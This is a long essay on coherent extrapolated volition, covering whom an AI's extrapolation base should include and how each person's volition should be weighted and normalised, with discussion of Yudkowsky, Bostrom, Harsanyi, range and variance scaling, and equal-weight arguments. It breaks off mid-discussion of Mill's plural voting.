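# How much each person should count in a collective extrapolated volition

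## Extrapolated volition and the question of whom to count

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposed goal for an AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future. An AI with this goal would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, find where those wishes agree, and act on the agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his worries was that programmers who wrote their own moral principles into such an AI would get some of them wrong, and that everyone else would have to live with the errors permanently. An AI that worked from humanity's extrapolated wishes could correct for those errors, but its designers would still have to decide whose wishes to include and how much each person counts.

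### From one person's volition to humanity's

Yudkowsky begins with a man, Fred, who faces two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, wrongly guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's decision but says his volition is for box B, because Fred wanted whichever box held the diamond and chose A only because he was mistaken about the contents. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky offers several ways of describing what went wrong: Fred is disappointed when he opens the box, he later wishes he had chosen the other, and he would have chosen the other if he had known one simple fact. In this case, all of them identify box B as Fred's volition.

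Extrapolation raises the same question across a much larger gap. Suppose we ask Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, what the code of a superintelligent AI should look like. He would need years of education before he could answer, and he would have to settle moral questions that he cannot yet put into words. The different people he might become in the process would write different programs. Yet some of his present wishes are relevant. He would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he does not know what a paperclip is.

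On Yudkowsky's account, the AI should imagine people who know more, think faster and better, are closer to the people they wish they were, and have "grown up farther together" instead of reasoning alone. Becoming the person one wishes to be is the most contentious of these changes, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with a darker Fred. This Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he wants to protect others. An AI that could inspect his mind would find that he hates Steve and made up that reason. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he felt less hatred, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Counting Fred in CEV therefore means counting an edited Fred, whom the present Fred might accept only after a good deal of argument.

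Yudkowsky has three measures of how far to trust such an edit, which he admits are ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, as when anyone can say only that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, you might refuse the banana if you had it and complain if you did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to you as you are now. It is short if you would readily agree once you heard the explanation (the diamond), medium if you would first need long education and argument (Steve), and long if you would find the result incomprehensible. The AI acts less readily on a wish that has more spread, muddle or distance.

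Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on a reference site about making advanced AI do what people intend, illustrates the step from one person to many with a simple example. Two people ask for juice, and you can bring only one kind. If there is a kind they both like, you bring that. If not, you find one that the first person likes and the second is lukewarm about, and use a coin toss or something similar to decide who wins. A coin toss weights the two people equally, since each has the same chance. Letting the thirstier one choose would weight them differently, and would not obviously be worse.

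In Yudkowsky's proposal, a population's volitions cohere where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, those wishes are clear and predictable, and no strong disagreement opposes them. Nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes might include not being turned into paperclips, and the AI should act on that. People might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should not interfere with that choice. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent a specific disaster than to steer everyone into a specific future. If it finds no coherence, the attempt should fail visibly and do no harm.

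The programmers write only the initial dynamic, the first procedure for extrapolating and combining volitions. It only has to be good enough to work out what code humanity would want to run, which might be a very different procedure, or no AI at all. Yudkowsky was unsure how much of the method for finding coherence belonged in this first step. Soon after drafting the rules, he worried in the same paper that requiring compromise would make the first procedure too hard to replace, and he demoted them to features of a world that people might choose later. The 2004 paper is thus definite about whose volitions go in at the start, but much less so about how they combine.

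### The extrapolation base

Yudkowsky starts the extrapolation from the billions of humans who exist today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in chapter 13 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calls the set of individuals whose volitions the AI extrapolates the extrapolation base, and he treats it as one of several settings that the proposal leaves open. He observes that answering "everybody" raises many further questions, such as whether to include embryos and fetuses; people who are brain-dead, in a permanent vegetative state, or severely demented; the dead; and people not yet born. He also asks about higher animals and other sentient creatures, digital minds, and extraterrestrials.

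Bostrom also asks about split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres no longer communicate normally. He asks whether each hemisphere should have its own weight and, if so, whether that weight should equal the weight of an ordinary person's entire brain. This rare case is the only one in the list where he asks how much someone should count as well as whether they should. It also shows that "one person, one share" presupposes an agreed way of telling where one person stops and another begins.

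The cases in the list are difficult for different reasons. An embryo has no wishes to extrapolate from. A person with dementia may now have different wishes from those they had before the illness. Nobody yet knows who will exist in the future, and the number and identity of future people may depend on what the AI does.

Bostrom mentions the option of starting with only the adults alive when work on the AI begins, and letting their extrapolated volition decide whether to widen the base. He adds that the marginal cases are few, so the result may not depend much on exactly who is included. That is plausible for fetuses or patients in a vegetative state, but much less so for children and future generations, whom an adults-only base would also leave out. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the share of living humans under 15 at about a quarter, and points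 out that future generations could vastly outnumber everyone now alive.

### Where weight belongs among the design decisions

Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, approaches CEV as a problem in social choice, the study of how to derive a group's decision from its members' views. He argues that the designers of any such scheme have to make three decisions before the process runs. They have to decide whose values the AI takes into account (standing), how to find out what each of those individuals values (measurement), and how to combine the results into one view that can guide the AI (aggregation).

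His running example is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from people. It can go faster, which suits the passengers, or use less energy, which suits nearly everyone else. One study he cites found a 13% difference in energy efficiency per mile depending on the car's programming. If the car learns only from its passengers, everyone else who lives with the pollution lacks standing.

Suppose the passenger is an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. The car will speed if it infers her values from her driving but not if it infers them from a questionnaire, and both methods have some claim to measure her real view. CEV partly answers this problem by having the AI use the view she would reach on reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to hold that having children is wrong and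 that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar did not favour this conclusion before he thought it through. One philosopher is weak evidence for a general tendency, and Baum leaves open whether such cases are typical. But the example shows that the choice of measurement can change what a person's share of influence supports, even if the size of the share stays the same.

Aggregating preferences is hard even when everyone counts equally. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each option loses to another by majority vote. Designers who have decided how much each person counts therefore still have to choose a rule for combining their preferences.

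Weight itself belongs mostly to aggregation, and Baum discusses it there, for instance when he asks whether the views of nonhuman beings should count for as much as those of humans. But it has a foot in standing as well. If *w* is the number that a rule assigns to an individual, then standing is the question whether *w* is zero or more than zero, and weight is the question how large it is. The extrapolation base is simply everyone whose *w* is above zero. Seen this way, a quarrel over whether chimpanzees are in or out has more than two possible answers, because someone could propose to count them for a tenth of a person, or a thousandth. (Small weights do not guarantee small influence. Baum mentions bacteria, which outnumber humans so heavily that even a minute weight for each could swamp every human being.)

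Designers can also end up with weights they never chose. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. Tay updated with every exchange, so users who sent more messages had more influence, whether or not anyone at Microsoft intended this. A vocal minority soon taught it to be obscene. Baum thinks that giving each individual an equal say might have turned out better.

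### Having a voice and receiving care

An individual's interests can affect what a CEV does in two ways. The individual may have a voice, meaning that the AI extrapolates her volition and combines it, at some positive weight, with the others. Or those who have a voice may care about her, so that what they jointly want includes her doing well. Suppose pigs are outside the extrapolation base, so their weight is zero. Some of the people inside may still hold, on reflection, that a pig's suffering matters as much as a person's, and the AI will take that into account as part of those people's volitions. How much a being's welfare matters and how much say it should have are separate questions, and a high answer to one does not require a high answer to the other.

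Arbital uses the distinction to explain why the base should leave out nonhuman mammals. If people ought to care about mammals, then they would come to care if they knew more and thought longer, and their extrapolated volitions would reflect that. If people ought not to care, then including mammals in the base would make a mistake permanent. An extrapolated animal might also want very strange things. One can care whether a cow suffers and still not want the future to depend on the wishes of a cow made vastly more intelligent. Baum raises the related problem that no human designer knows what it is like to be a cow, and any method of measuring its values would rest on sweeping assumptions.

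These arguments would also justify leaving out most of humanity, as the Arbital article acknowledges. The AI's builders could argue that if they ought to care about everyone else, their own extrapolated volitions will ensure that they do, and that other people's volitions might contain horrors. To keep the argument from excluding people, the article adds that animals neither sponsor the project nor get angry at people who try to take over the world. That reason is political and has little bearing on what animals deserve. A better reason for caring about a being without counting its volition, where it applies, is that the being has a welfare but no views that anyone could responsibly extrapolate. Yudkowsky's example is a human infant. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult, so an AI that followed the infant's own volition too literally might turn it into something its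 parents would weep over. Such a being is probably safer if its future is decided by others who want it to grow up.

Relying on people who care about animals to protect them has a drawback. According to the Arbital article, those people must spend influence that they could have used for something else. The article describes this as fair and predicts that it will take little influence, because hardly anyone in a world with superintelligence would gain much from hurting animals, so even a small group that strongly objected ought to prevail. Bostrom is less confident. He warns that if the AI acts only where there is broad agreement, an ungenerous bloc inside the base could stop it from protecting animals or digital minds outside it, and the outcome could be morally rotten.

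Whether outsiders need a voice of their own depends largely on how much the insiders would have to give up and how attached they are to the outsiders. Baum thinks that leaving out children may do little damage so long as their parents have standing, because parents invest so heavily in them. He is far more worried about future generations, because studies generally find that people value those who will live later less. He has similar fears for livestock if farm robots learn their values only from humans. The optimistic case in the Arbital article is most persuasive for cruelty that benefits nobody. It gives much less assurance where protecting the outsiders would require the insiders to give up something they still want after reflection, so the case for giving outsiders their own voice is stronger there.

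### What Yudkowsky now makes of the proposal

Nobody is about to run a CEV, and Yudkowsky does not think anyone should try it early. The Arbital article presents it as a goal for people who are extremely confident they can make an AI pursue a very complicated target, and says the first advanced AI should instead carry out limited tasks. CEV would require an AI to act on its own in an open-ended way, which is harder to make safe, and even phrases like "know more" are hard to define without tacitly building in values. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV was probably not a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt at all, however long they had to deliberate.

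According to the article, the idea could still help people who differ about nearly everything to agree now on what a later AI should do, before anybody knows whom the result would favour. They would have to settle the weights now too, because the weights are among the terms they would be accepting. One commenter on the article doubted that people would accept them easily, and imagined an argument. Alice wants equal weight for every living person. Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, thinks that weight should follow people's present influence in the world. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count all the humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count the people of future generations. The commenter did not find any of these proposals so natural a point of agreement that the other four people would have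 to stop arguing for their own.

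## What a weight is and when it means anything

Suppose that the AI has finished extrapolating. For every person in the extrapolation base it now has a utility function, which gives each possible future a number, higher if the person would prefer that future on reflection. The simplest way to combine these functions is to multiply each by that person's weight and add the results:

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

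Here *u*₁ is the first person's utility function, *w*₁ is her weight, and *n* is the number of people in the base. The AI then chooses the future with the highest *W*. Setting every *w* to 1 gives everyone the same weight, but this doesn't determine how much each person counts until the designers have also decided how to measure one person's utilities against another's.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

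The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem concerns lotteries, in which a person knows how probable each outcome is but not which one she will get. It assumes that each person has consistent preferences over lotteries. She can rank any two of them, her ranking does not jump when a probability changes very slightly, and if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does when the same third possibility is mixed equally into both. Such a person acts as if she were maximising the probability-weighted average of some utility function. Harsanyi assumes that the group's preferences (here, the AI's) are consistent in the same way. He also assumes a Pareto condition, roughly that if everybody prefers one lottery to another, so does the AI.

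An AI that meets these conditions must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The version of this result in Karni and Weymark's *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024) also requires the AI to favour any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, which makes every weight positive.

Other rules can lead an AI to choose an option when everyone would prefer another. For example, suppose outcome X gives one person a utility of 1 and another person 0, Y gives them 0 and 1, and Z gives each of them 0.4. An egalitarian AI scores each outcome by the utility of whoever does worse, so X and Y score 0 and Z scores 0.4. Offered a choice between Z and a coin toss between X and Y, it takes Z. But each person's expected utility from the coin toss is 0.5, so both would have preferred the coin toss.

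The blog post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* treats this kind of result as decisive. People who dislike adding utilities often worry that someone could have such enormous utilities that maximizing the sum would give her everything. The post argues that they should accept this, because any other rule could lead the AI to do something worse for everyone.

Commenters questioned the assumptions. Real people's preferences are not consistent in the required way, although extrapolation might make them so. People also disagree about probabilities, and two people may both favour a bet only because each expects to win it. CEV partly avoids this problem because the extrapolated people would know what the AI knows.

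A more serious problem came from a commenter who imagined two agents, one wanting 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and the other wanting 90% of it turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave both at least as well off as if they had fought has to prefer a coin toss between the two outcomes to certain paperclips and also to certain staples. No weighted sum can do that, because the sum for the toss lies halfway between the sums for the two certain outcomes and so cannot be higher than both. Anyone who thinks that fairness sometimes demands a coin toss, as it might between the two people who want different juices, therefore has to reject one of Harsanyi's conditions, most naturally the one requiring the AI's own preferences to be consistent under risk. The agents could also toss the coin first and then build an AI with whichever goal wins.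 The commenter thought this worked technically but was unsatisfying, because the two agents would have found the compromise themselves and the AI would not embody it.

### Why "equal weight" is empty without a scale

We learn very little about the weights from the theorem, even if we accept it. If we multiply every number in a person's utility function by ten, her preferences stay the same, because every option and lottery keeps its place in her ranking. But she now counts ten times as much in the sum, unless we also cut her weight to a tenth of what it was. Nothing in her preferences shows which function is the right one. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord give the example of Alice, who prefers coffee to tea, and Bob, who prefers beer to vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning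 to the claim that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's.

This makes it easy to describe almost any arrangement as equal. Suppose an AI nearly ignores you, giving your utility function a weight of 0.001 and everyone else's a weight of 1. If we divide all your utilities by a thousand, which leaves your preferences unchanged, and raise your weight to 1, every weight is the same and the AI behaves exactly as before. The same rescaling works for any AI that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions and gives everyone some positive weight.

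The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem does not even show that the sum is a sum of wellbeing. Karni and Weymark explain that the consistency conditions restrict only how people rank lotteries, and that many functions produce the same ranking, including some that stretch the scale unevenly. Harsanyi's sum needs functions on which a lottery's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, and it takes a further argument to show that these functions measure how well someone's life goes. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend Harsanyi by assuming that a utilitarian ranking by total utility already exists for choices without risk, and that it can extend to lotteries in a way that meets his conditions. Any observer who obeys those conditions must then use a weighted version of the same total. This restores much of the connection with utilitarianism, but different people's utilities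 may still have different weights. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, finds that one can often separate the weights from the utilities after giving up expected utility theory, the theory of rational choice that Harsanyi's theorem assumes. That does not help designers who want their AI to satisfy that theory.

A weight means something definite if it states a rate of exchange. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo look at how a planner's choices trade one person's chance of her best outcome against another person's chance of his, where any increase in the chance of a person's best outcome comes from an equal decrease in the chance of their worst. If the AI would give up at most two percentage points of Bob's chance for one of Alice's, Alice counts twice as much as Bob on this measure. But a designer could equally well compare each person's best outcome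 with the world as it is today, and on that measure the same AI might favour Bob.

### What the range and variance scales make equal

Normalisation means choosing a common scale on which to add different people's preferences. Range normalisation sets everyone's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) show that adding everyone's preferences on this scale is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for collective choice.

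Karni and Weymark reach the same rule from Harsanyi's conditions and a requirement of impartiality. The requirement is that society should be indifferent between two lotteries if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between them and nobody else cares. They measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. Suppose Alice finds coffee as good as a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, and tea as good as a 60% chance of her best and a 40% chance of her worst. Her preference for coffee over tea then has a strength of 0.1. They present the requirement as a moral judgement, and acknowledge that it means treating people as equally capable of wellbeing even if they are not.

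Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer to equalise variance, a standard measure of how widely a person's utilities spread around their average. They think this comes closest to giving everyone an "equal say". (Their article is mostly about someone unsure which moral theory is true, with theories in the place of people, but they believe that the arguments bear on both problems.)

Equalizing variance is most appealing when people care about different numbers of things. Suppose that, out of 1,000 options, Ann loves one and is indifferent among the rest, while Ben likes half and dislikes the other half. The range scale puts each person's best option at 1 and worst at 0. But Ann has no stake in any choice that excludes her favorite, so Ben's preferences will decide far more choices. Equalizing variance compensates for this by making the gap between Ann's best and worst options about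 16 times the size of Ben's.

The two scales can give different results even with only two people and four options. In the example below, the people have equal weights, and each person's utilities already run from 0 to 1.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum with equal range | 1.45 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sum with equal variance | 3.92 | 3.85 | 1.41 | 0 |

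On the range scale, moving from Q to P raises person 1's utility by 0.5 and lowers person 2's by 0.55, so Q has the slightly higher total. Equalising variance means dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The variance is 0.125 for person 1 and about 0.169 for person 2, which gives standard deviations of about 0.354 and 0.411. After the division, P scores 2.83 + 1.09 = 3.92 and Q scores 1.41 + 2.43, or about 3.85, so P now has the higher total. Person 1's utilities are less spread out because two of her options are in the middle of her range, so they are multiplied by a factor about 16% larger than person 2's. Any factor more than 10% larger would put P ahead.

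Neither person has changed her mind, and both calculations give them equal weight. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing how to aggregate is itself a moral decision rather than a neutral technical step, and the example supports this. There are also other ways to give the two people equal weight. Equalising the distance from each person's average to her best option gives P, while equalising the distance from her average to her worst gives Q.

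Options that nobody would choose can also change the result. Listing S twice, as though it were two options, switches the variance result from P to Q, by about 3.86 to 3.81. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes his work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, Stuart Armstrong regards this sort of sensitivity as a serious fault. The variance result can even depend on whether the calculation distinguishes two situations that differ only in something nobody cares about, such as the exact colour of the light from a distant star.

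Range normalisation ignores duplicates, but it is sensitive to extremes. Adding an option T that gives person 1 a utility of 0 and person 2 a utility of −0.2 stretches person 2's range from 1 to 1.2, even though nobody wants T. Rescaling her utilities to run from 0 to 1 then shrinks the differences between her other options, and P now beats Q by about 1.54 to 1.50.

This matters for CEV because the options include everything that a superintelligence could bring about, including many horrors that nobody would propose. A commenter on Armstrong's post disliked letting such remote possibilities decide what actually happens, and suggested a scale on which one extra dollar is worth the same to everybody. That scale gives strange results for people who have little use for dollars, because making a dollar worth as much to them as to anyone else means inflating the value of everything else they want.

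Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord advise fixing one scale across all of an agent's possible choices. An agent that works out a new scale for each choice can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A fixed scale prevents this, but the designers must still specify which possible choices to include in the calculation and how likely each is. Armstrong found that range normalisation had the best formal properties, though he was most drawn to using the distance from the average to the best. He wrote that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because no scale was better in every respect. A proposal to give everyone equal weight is therefore incomplete until it specifies a scale and a set of options.

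### Equal influence and equal chances

Designers can also treat people equally without comparing their utilities. Bostrom's parliamentary model, which Arbital describes, was originally a method for acting when unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets a limited amount of influence, and more of it can go to the decisions that matter most under that theory. If people take the place of theories, each person gets the same amount of influence to use across decisions.

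Suppose two people face two decisions. The first person gains 9 if she gets her way on the first decision and 1 if she gets her way on the second, and the other person's gains are the reverse. If they settle both decisions by tossing a coin, each can expect to gain 5. If each uses her influence on the decision that matters more to her, each gains 9. Multiplying one person's figures by a thousand would not change this bargain, because each person only has to compare her own two gains.

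Such a parliament still has weights. Armstrong points out that any agreement that cannot be improved for everyone at once is equivalent, ties aside, to maximising some weighted sum. The bargaining sets those weights, not the designers, so they depend on what everyone else wants and on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Someone whose wishes fit well with other people's may get far more than someone with the same share of influence whose wishes do not.

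A lottery is simpler. Each of *n* people has a 1/*n* chance that the AI will follow only that person's wishes. In the example with four options, this means tossing a coin between P and Q, which gives person 1 an expected utility of 0.75 and person 2 an expected utility of 0.725. Bargaining could not improve on the toss here, since any change in the odds would help one person and hurt the other. But a lottery ignores how much people care, so somebody with a mild preference for P has the same chance of getting their way as somebody desperate for Q. Bostrom's original model also used such a lottery as the baseline for bargaining, which can give people with hostile aims a dangerous advantage.

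### Nominal and effective weight

All of these methods concern nominal weight, the number that a rule assigns to a person before it combines people's volitions. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper says almost nothing about scales. It says more about effective weight, which is how far a person's volition moves the result, and it plainly allows effective weight to differ between people.

In Yudkowsky's account, people add more to coherence when they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and opponents subtract less when their opposition is muddled. He says this is not a majority vote, and suggests that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%.

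If we add up equally weighted preferences, the 10% prevail only if each of them cares more than six times as much as each member of the 60%. On the range scale, for instance, if everyone in the larger group has 0.05 at stake, everyone in the smaller group must have more than 0.30. If muddle halved the force of the larger group's preference, a little over three times as much would be enough. These calculations go beyond what Yudkowsky says. He gives no formula, no rate at which muddle should reduce a person's influence, and no way to compare the strength of different people's wishes, which is the problem of scale again. He says only that the 60% "might be countered". That could mean that the AI leaves the matter alone rather than giving the 10% what they want, which would fit his view that a "no" should carry more force than a "yes".

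Of his three measures, spread fits most easily into a weighted sum. If a person has a 70% chance of ending up in favour of a policy and a 30% chance of ending up opposed to it just as strongly, her average support is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of what it would be if she were certain to favour it. Someone equally likely to favour or oppose the policy, with equal strength, adds nothing to the sum on that question, whatever weight she is given.

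A person's average support already reflects how unpredictable she is, so discounting her again for it would be a mistake. Yudkowsky points out that an AI may predict a population much better than it can predict any single member, and imagines one that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposition. Suppose every individual has an 80% chance of agreeing. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1, each person's average support is 0.6, and the total is the same as if 80% of people were certain to agree and 20% certain to disagree. A further penalty for each person's uncertainty would make the AI treat a very predictable collective agreement as a weak one.

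Muddle causes more trouble, because a muddled person may not have a utility function at all. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No assignment of numbers fits those choices, so there is no *u* to multiply by her *w*. Arbital suggests several ways to help her anyway, such as giving her whatever she would pick if offered all three at once, or working out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular. These methods can give different answers, so the choice of method can matter as much as her weight.

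The discount for distance favours people whose present opinions are close to their considered ones. Fred, the hunter-gatherer, would need years of education before he could judge the code of an AI, whereas a software engineer might need months. If both had the same nominal weight, the engineer would probably have more effective weight on that question. Yudkowsky applies the discount out of caution about long extrapolations, which implies no lower regard for Fred. How much the discount matters depends on the question, since on questions about the distant future, nearly everyone may have about as far to go as Fred.

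These rules may not govern even the first thing the AI does, since Yudkowsky soon demoted them to auxiliary rules. He wanted to let a strong enough agreement rewrite the initial dynamic outright, so the rules that give a person her effective weight might last only until the first rewrite.

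## Equal weight for every living person

CEV as Yudkowsky describes it starts by giving every living human the same nominal weight. His arguments for this are scattered across his 2004 paper and the later Arbital article. They separately address what the AI's builders deserve, how the builders should behave, how to stop people fighting over the AI, and what people could easily agree on. Some of these arguments support including everyone more strongly than they support giving everyone equal weight.

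### The builders' claim and anonymity

Yudkowsky writes that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else." He tests disagreement with the example of Dennis, who believes that fairness entitles him to own the world. The builders will take advice from anybody, but they delete the adviser's name from it before they read it. Dennis can then no longer tell them to give the world to Dennis, and nobody else has any reason to recommend it. The best general advice he can still give is to ignore claims like his.

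This stops Dennis, but not a more careful claimant, because rules like "count the AI's builders twice" and "weight people by their wealth" name nobody. A stronger condition, which voting theorists call anonymity, rules these out. It requires the result to stay the same when any two people exchange ballots.

Kenneth May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) considers votes between two options in which each person may support either one or abstain. It shows that simple majority voting is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a verdict (possibly a tie), exchanging ballots must make no difference (anonymity), the two options must be treated alike, and a single voter moving towards an option must be enough to break a tie in its favour. Anonymity means that only the number of voters on each side can matter.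 If the numbers are equal, a rule that treats the options alike has to declare a tie. One more supporter then breaks the tie, and further supporters cannot undo the win.

May's theorem assumes equal votes through its anonymity condition, so it does not prove that people should have them. Without that condition, a rule that gives one voter three votes and everyone else one would satisfy all the others. CEV is not a majority vote, since strong preferences can outweigh weak ones, but anonymity also applies to the weighted sum. If Alice and Bob have fixed weights and swap utility functions measured on a common scale, the total for each future will always stay the same only if their weights are equal. Anonymity therefore excludes extra weight for wealth or for having built the AI. It allows extra weight for having more at stake if the AI reads a person's stake off her utility function, because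 the extra weight would then move to Bob along with Alice's function.

Even with equal weights, the builders would have more influence than everyone else. They write the initial dynamic, and Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable versions might lead humanity to different lasting results. If the first version gave an unacceptable result, he would let them try others, up to about three in all. He calculates that choosing among three versions would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three), which nobody outside the project would have.

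### What people have equally

People differ in intelligence, judgement and kindness, so anyone who defends anonymity needs to explain why these differences should not affect how much a person counts. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), bases equality on the capacity to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. He holds that everyone with at least a minimum of this capacity is owed equal justice, and that a greater capacity earns nothing extra. He calls this kind of property a range property. Being inside a circle is another example, since a point near the edge is inside the circle just as much as a point at the centre.

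The obvious objection is that if the capacity matters so much, more of it ought to matter more. Rawls's circle shows that people can share a property equally while differing in the abilities beneath it, but it does not show that we should care only about the shared property. Ian Carter tries to show this in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011). He argues that respecting people as agents involves declining to grade their abilities once they have enough to count as agents, which he calls opacity respect. Jeremy Waldron, in *One Another's Equals* (2017), relies on several capacities together, including reason, moral agency and love. He accepts that people have them to different degrees, and that the differences may matter for other purposes.

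Carter's view fits awkwardly with CEV, because the AI has to look inside Fred's mind to extrapolate his volition. It might discover, for example, that he hates Steve and has invented a better reason for wanting to kill him. A defender of CEV could say that the AI uses what it finds only to work out what Fred wants, not to decide how much he counts. That would keep the part of opacity that equal weight needs. But the discounts for muddle and distance break this rule, because they reduce Fred's effective weight based on what the AI finds in his head. On Carter's view, these discounts would need a separate justification, and Yudkowsky's caution about long extrapolations might provide one.

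Equal status also does not guarantee an equal say. A doctor and her patient are moral equals, but the patient has far more say over his own operation. Basic equality makes equal weight a natural default in a decision that affects everyone, so anyone who wants more weight has to justify it, but it does not rule out such a justification. Rawls's version covers infants, because he counts a capacity that has yet to develop, but it leaves open what we owe to people who permanently lack the capacity he describes.

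### How considerate builders would behave

Builders who claim no special privilege still have to give the AI some goal. Arbital argues that doing what everyone would agree on if they knew what the AI knew is "just about the least jerky thing you can do", because the alternatives are worse. If the builders gave everyone a volcano lair because they think volcano lairs are neat, they would be inconsiderate to everyone who doesn't want one. If they granted people's literal requests, people would hurt themselves with foolish wishes. If they extrapolated only their friends' volitions, they would ignore everybody else.

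This is a reasonable argument against leaving people out, but a weaker one against unequal weights, because none of the rejected options includes everyone while counting some people more. The commenter who imagined five rival weightings also asked what someone who became dictator of the world tomorrow should do if they didn't want to be a jerk. The dictator could divide all resources equally among the living or leave things as they are, and people could fairly object to either. Equal weight in a CEV is similar to the equal division, since it takes influence from people who now have a lot of it. One can answer that their current influence never gave a researcher or a minister the right to settle humanity's whole future, so equal weight takes away nothing they were entitled to. That is a good answer to someone who claims a right to more weight, but it won't sway someone who claims no such right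 and could stop the project.

Yudkowsky also argues for equality by imagining AI builders whose values appal him. They are al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to make an AI safe and afraid that their own errors might ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, but he might accept advice that he would also want them to follow, such as distrusting his present opinions and working from what he would think if he knew more. They would also tell him to include the whole world, because they could never persuade him to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky follows this advice himself.

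Someone who is sure that she is right and the terrorists are wrong may see no reason to follow rules designed for them. The argument is meant for people who suspect they could be just as badly mistaken without noticing. For them it supports equal weights as well as inclusion, since each side would reject any inequality it expected to favour the other. The two sides could still agree on an inequality that favoured neither, such as extra weight for the old.

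### Giving people less to fight over

If every serious project would count the same people in the same way, it would matter much less which one finished first. Yudkowsky wanted the initial dynamic to give people no motive to fight over it, though he admitted he did not know whether two equally cautious projects would still find something to fight about. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* is more hopeful, because they expect most conflicts of values to concern how people's own lives go and think the universe has enough resources for people to live in very different ways.

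Such an agreement needs terms that people can settle on. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone they could not communicate with. Grand Central Station was a popular answer, because each person expected the other to think of it. Arbital describes "everyone alive" as a focal point of this kind. It includes everyone in present-day politics and leaves out the dead, who cannot protest.

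The article also considers what would happen if Alice sought special treatment by asking Carol to support an AI based on Alice's volition instead of Bob's. Carol has no reason to agree unless she expects her own considered wishes to be closer to Alice's than to Bob's. But if Carol cares about how closely the AI matches her own wishes, she would do better to ask for one based on her own volition, and everyone else can ask for the same.

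Arbital compares CEV to a method that two physicists could accept for settling a disagreement about the electron's mass. They would let an AI work it out from the evidence, each expecting to be proved right. The comparison is less convincing for weights, because the weights help determine a CEV's answer, while the electron's mass is the same whichever method the physicists choose. Someone who can see that a particular weighting would favour her side has a reason to hold out for it.

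Schelling thought that focal points matter even in open bargaining, where people may have years to talk, because each side wants to stop at a point where the other will not expect it to concede more. Equal shares are one such point, but unfortunately the existing distribution of influence is another.

### Weight by wisdom or kindness

John Stuart Mill believed that nearly every adult should have a vote and that some should have several. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859) he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer or a doctor, using occupation as rough evidence of an educated mind. *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) adds that property alone should earn no extra votes, that a poor person should be able to earn them by passing an examination, and that the educated must never have enough votes to outvote everyone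 else combined.

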